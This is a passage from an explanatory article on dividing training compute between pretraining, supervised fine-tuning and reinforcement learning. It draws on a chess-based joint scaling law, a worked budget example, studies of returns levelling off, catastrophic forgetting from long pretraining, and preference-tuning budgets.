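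The comparison also shows how much a first tuning run helps, but not how much a second would add. To split a budget well, a developer needs to know how much a little more compute in each stage would improve the model. If moving 1% of the compute from pretraining to tuning improves the model, the developer should keep moving compute until the gain disappears.

### An experiment with chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both stages together. They chose chess because software can check every move and because small models can already play it, which made dozens of training runs affordable. Training had three stages:

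1. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next move in games between people on the website Lichess.
2. In SFT, the models trained on 33,000 puzzles with written-out reasoning. The reasoning contained no words, only several ways the game might continue, followed by the best one.
3. In reinforcement learning, the models attempted more puzzles and earned a reward only if they found every move of the solution.

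For the main comparison, the researchers used models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and started reinforcement learning from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations.

With a small budget, the best results came from spending almost everything on pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less. For the 20-million-parameter model, reinforcement learning's share of the compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32%.

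### The joint law

Shen and colleagues summarized the results in one formula for the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that a model solves at the first attempt:

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − 20)

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

L is the pretraining loss on games held back from training, and C is the reinforcement learning compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score the model would reach with 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The slope g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C. With less than 10^20 FLOP, the bracket is negative and the score falls below f(L).

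A lower pretraining loss raises the score. The rank correlation between the two had a magnitude of 0.93 across models at 10^16 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and 0.99 at 10^20. More pretraining tokens also make the slope steeper, by roughly 0.017 for each tenfold increase. The number of parameters has a smaller effect on the slope.

The formula is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It approximates the early part of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found, but it has no ceiling, so it can't describe very long runs. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to show where their scores would level off. Among these, the models with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings.

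### One budget worked through

Suppose a developer has 4 × 10^19 FLOP for a model with 200 million parameters. Pretraining takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token and reinforcement learning takes 10. Giving a quarter of the budget to reinforcement learning therefore pays for 25 billion tokens of pretraining and 5 billion tokens of puzzle attempts. (SFT would take about 1% of the budget, which this example ignores.)

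The example also needs a loss and a slope, and the values here are illustrative. Suppose the pretraining gives a loss of 0.500, of which 0.033 comes from limited data, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 5 percentage points to the score. Then

f(0.500) = 0.242

score = 0.242 + 0.05 × (19 − 20) = 0.192

To compare other splits, the loss has to change with the amount of pretraining. Shen and colleagues found that the part due to limited data shrinks in proportion to tokens^(−0.68), which gives these results:

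| Share for reinforcement learning | Pretraining tokens | Loss | f(L) | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 billion | 0.496 | 25.2% | 18.3% |
| 25% | 25 billion | 0.500 | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 17 billion | 0.510 | 21.5% | 18.0% |

Giving fine-tuning any share of the compute from 20% to 35% yields a score within 0.2 percentage points of the best. At 10%, the model starts from a better base but gets too little training on puzzles, and at 50% the extra puzzle training doesn't make up for the weaker base.

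Shen and colleagues ran a similar search over many budgets and model sizes. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did. They also found that shares near the best one performed almost as well, but the range of good shares rose as the budget grew.

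The law's typical error was 1.9 percentage points when predicting a run left out of the fit, and 4.8 points when predicting all the 680-million-parameter runs from smaller models. Both errors are larger than the differences in the table, so the law is better evidence for the trend than for an exact share.

These shares are in FLOP, and a FLOP costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining because generating answers uses chips inefficiently. The law implies that this price difference hardly changes the best share of money, since ten times the spending still buys ten times the compute and therefore the same gain. But if each FLOP of reinforcement learning cost ten times as much as a pretraining FLOP, a quarter of the money would pay for only about 3% of the total FLOP.

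### What reinforcement learning did to the moves

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95%. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. Reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most likely, although a different wrong move remained likely.

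These mixed effects explain why success at the first attempt rose while success within 16 attempts hardly did. Consider three invented puzzles:

| Puzzle | Solved in one attempt, before and after | Solved within 16 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% → 90% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Hard, with the correct move strengthened | 3% → 20% | 39% → 97% |
| Hard, with a wrong move strengthened | 20% → 3% | 97% → 39% |
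| Average | 18% → 38% | 78% → 79% |

The easy puzzle accounts for the whole gain in the first column, but 16 attempts were already enough to solve it. The changes on the two hard puzzles cancel each other out.

In the experiment, success within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised this success rate further than spending the same compute on reinforcement learning. The best split therefore depends on how people will use the model. A developer should pretrain for longer if users can test many answers and keep the one that works than if they see only a single answer.

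The findings also bear on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. A formula that predicts the new move probabilities from the old ones, assuming reinforcement learning sharpened all the model's preferences equally, explained only 56–68% of the variation.

### A check on mathematics

Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside chess by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher final score, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster.

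This supports both parts of the law for ordinary text, but a single model size can't show how the best split changes with the budget. Shen and colleagues themselves warn against applying the chess figures to language models. Chess needs only 81 different tokens and no knowledge of the world, and its puzzles have exact solutions.

### Where gains level off

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models with up to 4 billion parameters to see where each stage stops helping. General language scores improved little beyond about 80 to 160 pretraining tokens per parameter. A 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46% to 52% as pretraining grew from 20 billion to 80 billion tokens, then rose less than a point over the next 80 billion. Scores after post-training also leveled off, and some scores on tasks other than mathematics fell when pretraining exceeded 160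 billion tokens.

Reinforcement learning also had a limit, which Qi and colleagues put at four to eight passes over the problems, or 50,000 to 100,000 problems, although accuracy rose slowly for somewhat longer. The success rate within 16 attempts fell substantially after four passes.

Shen and colleagues' explanation for the limit on pretraining is that the loss falls more and more slowly as pretraining continues, and the score after reinforcement learning follows the loss. Diminishing returns in the final model therefore don't necessarily mean that the two stages conflict.

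Qi and colleagues also show that a split between only two stages omits an important step, further pretraining on mathematics before SFT. After SFT, a model without this step solved 6% of a set of school problems, compared with 21% for a model given the best mixture of mathematical and general text. Without the step, reinforcement learning sometimes gave worse results than SFT alone.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* uses the 4-billion-parameter EvoLM models to estimate the cheapest way to improve performance on each question in a set of benchmarks. At its prices, a dollar buys about 12 million tokens of pretraining, 5,000 SFT examples or 2,000 problems for reinforcement learning. The starting model had already been trained on 160 billion tokens of general pretraining data and 100,000 SFT examples. More SFT was cheapest for half of the questions, reinforcement learning for a third, and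 more pretraining for 14%.

This is closer to a marginal comparison than the one from 2022, and it also favors post-training. However, the pretraining estimate uses only three checkpoints, and the test questions needed just a one-token answer, so the comparison provides little evidence about long answers or conversations.

### Can pretraining go on too long?

Developers often pretrain small models for much longer than Qi and colleagues' results suggest. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that very long pretraining can make the final model worse. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored about 2% lower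 on standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and no better than the 1.5-trillion-token one.

The problem did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the result doesn't show that larger models avoid the problem.

Springer and colleagues think that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. When they added the same amount of random noise to small models, those with more pretraining lost more of their ability. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for the damage:

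increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the parameters move)² × curvature

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their pretrained values. Moving them twice as far during fine-tuning increases the loss four times as much, and doubling the curvature doubles the increase.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, reply that the main cause is the learning rate, not the number of tokens. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

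Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove causation. The number of tokens may also matter. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those with more pretraining were still more fragile.

Either way, developers can reduce the damage without cutting pretraining short. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate that still teaches the task. Watts and colleagues trained an existing 1-billion-parameter model on another 50 billion tokens with a method designed to find regions of low curvature. The model then lost 31% less of its general ability when they fine-tuned it on mathematics. Over-long pretraining therefore looks more like a manageable risk than a firm limit, at least for SFT, since Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

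### The missing law for preference tuning

The joint law applies to rewards that a program can check exactly. The nearest equivalent for preference tuning is *Does RLHF Scale?* by Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), which starts from finished SFT models and doesn't vary pretraining. With a reward model of fixed size, larger language models gained less from RLHF. In the chess experiment, by contrast, models with more pretraining improved faster.

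A likely reason is that a chess solution stays correct however strong the player becomes, while a fixed reward model may not score a stronger model's better answers higher. More compute did not reliably help either. On a general chat test, training with 16 answers per prompt gave clearly worse results than training with fewer.

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) examines the narrower question of how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference pairs. With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, models did better when preference pairs made up most of the data. For helpfulness, summarizing and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT. Leaving out SFT hurt mathematics badly, but giving it less than 10% of the examples fixed most of the problem. The budget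 covers only fine-tuning data, so these results can't show when to stop pretraining.

A law for helpfulness or honesty would also need a form that allows quality to fall as compute grows, because real quality rises and then falls when training over-optimizes a reward model. The best split would depend on who judges helpfulness and, for honesty, on whether the preference data rewards it.

Compute also rarely limits preference tuning. A DPO run uses so little compute compared with pretraining that a developer could do several times as much preference tuning with almost no effect on the base model. Whether that would help depends mainly on the quality of the preference judgements.
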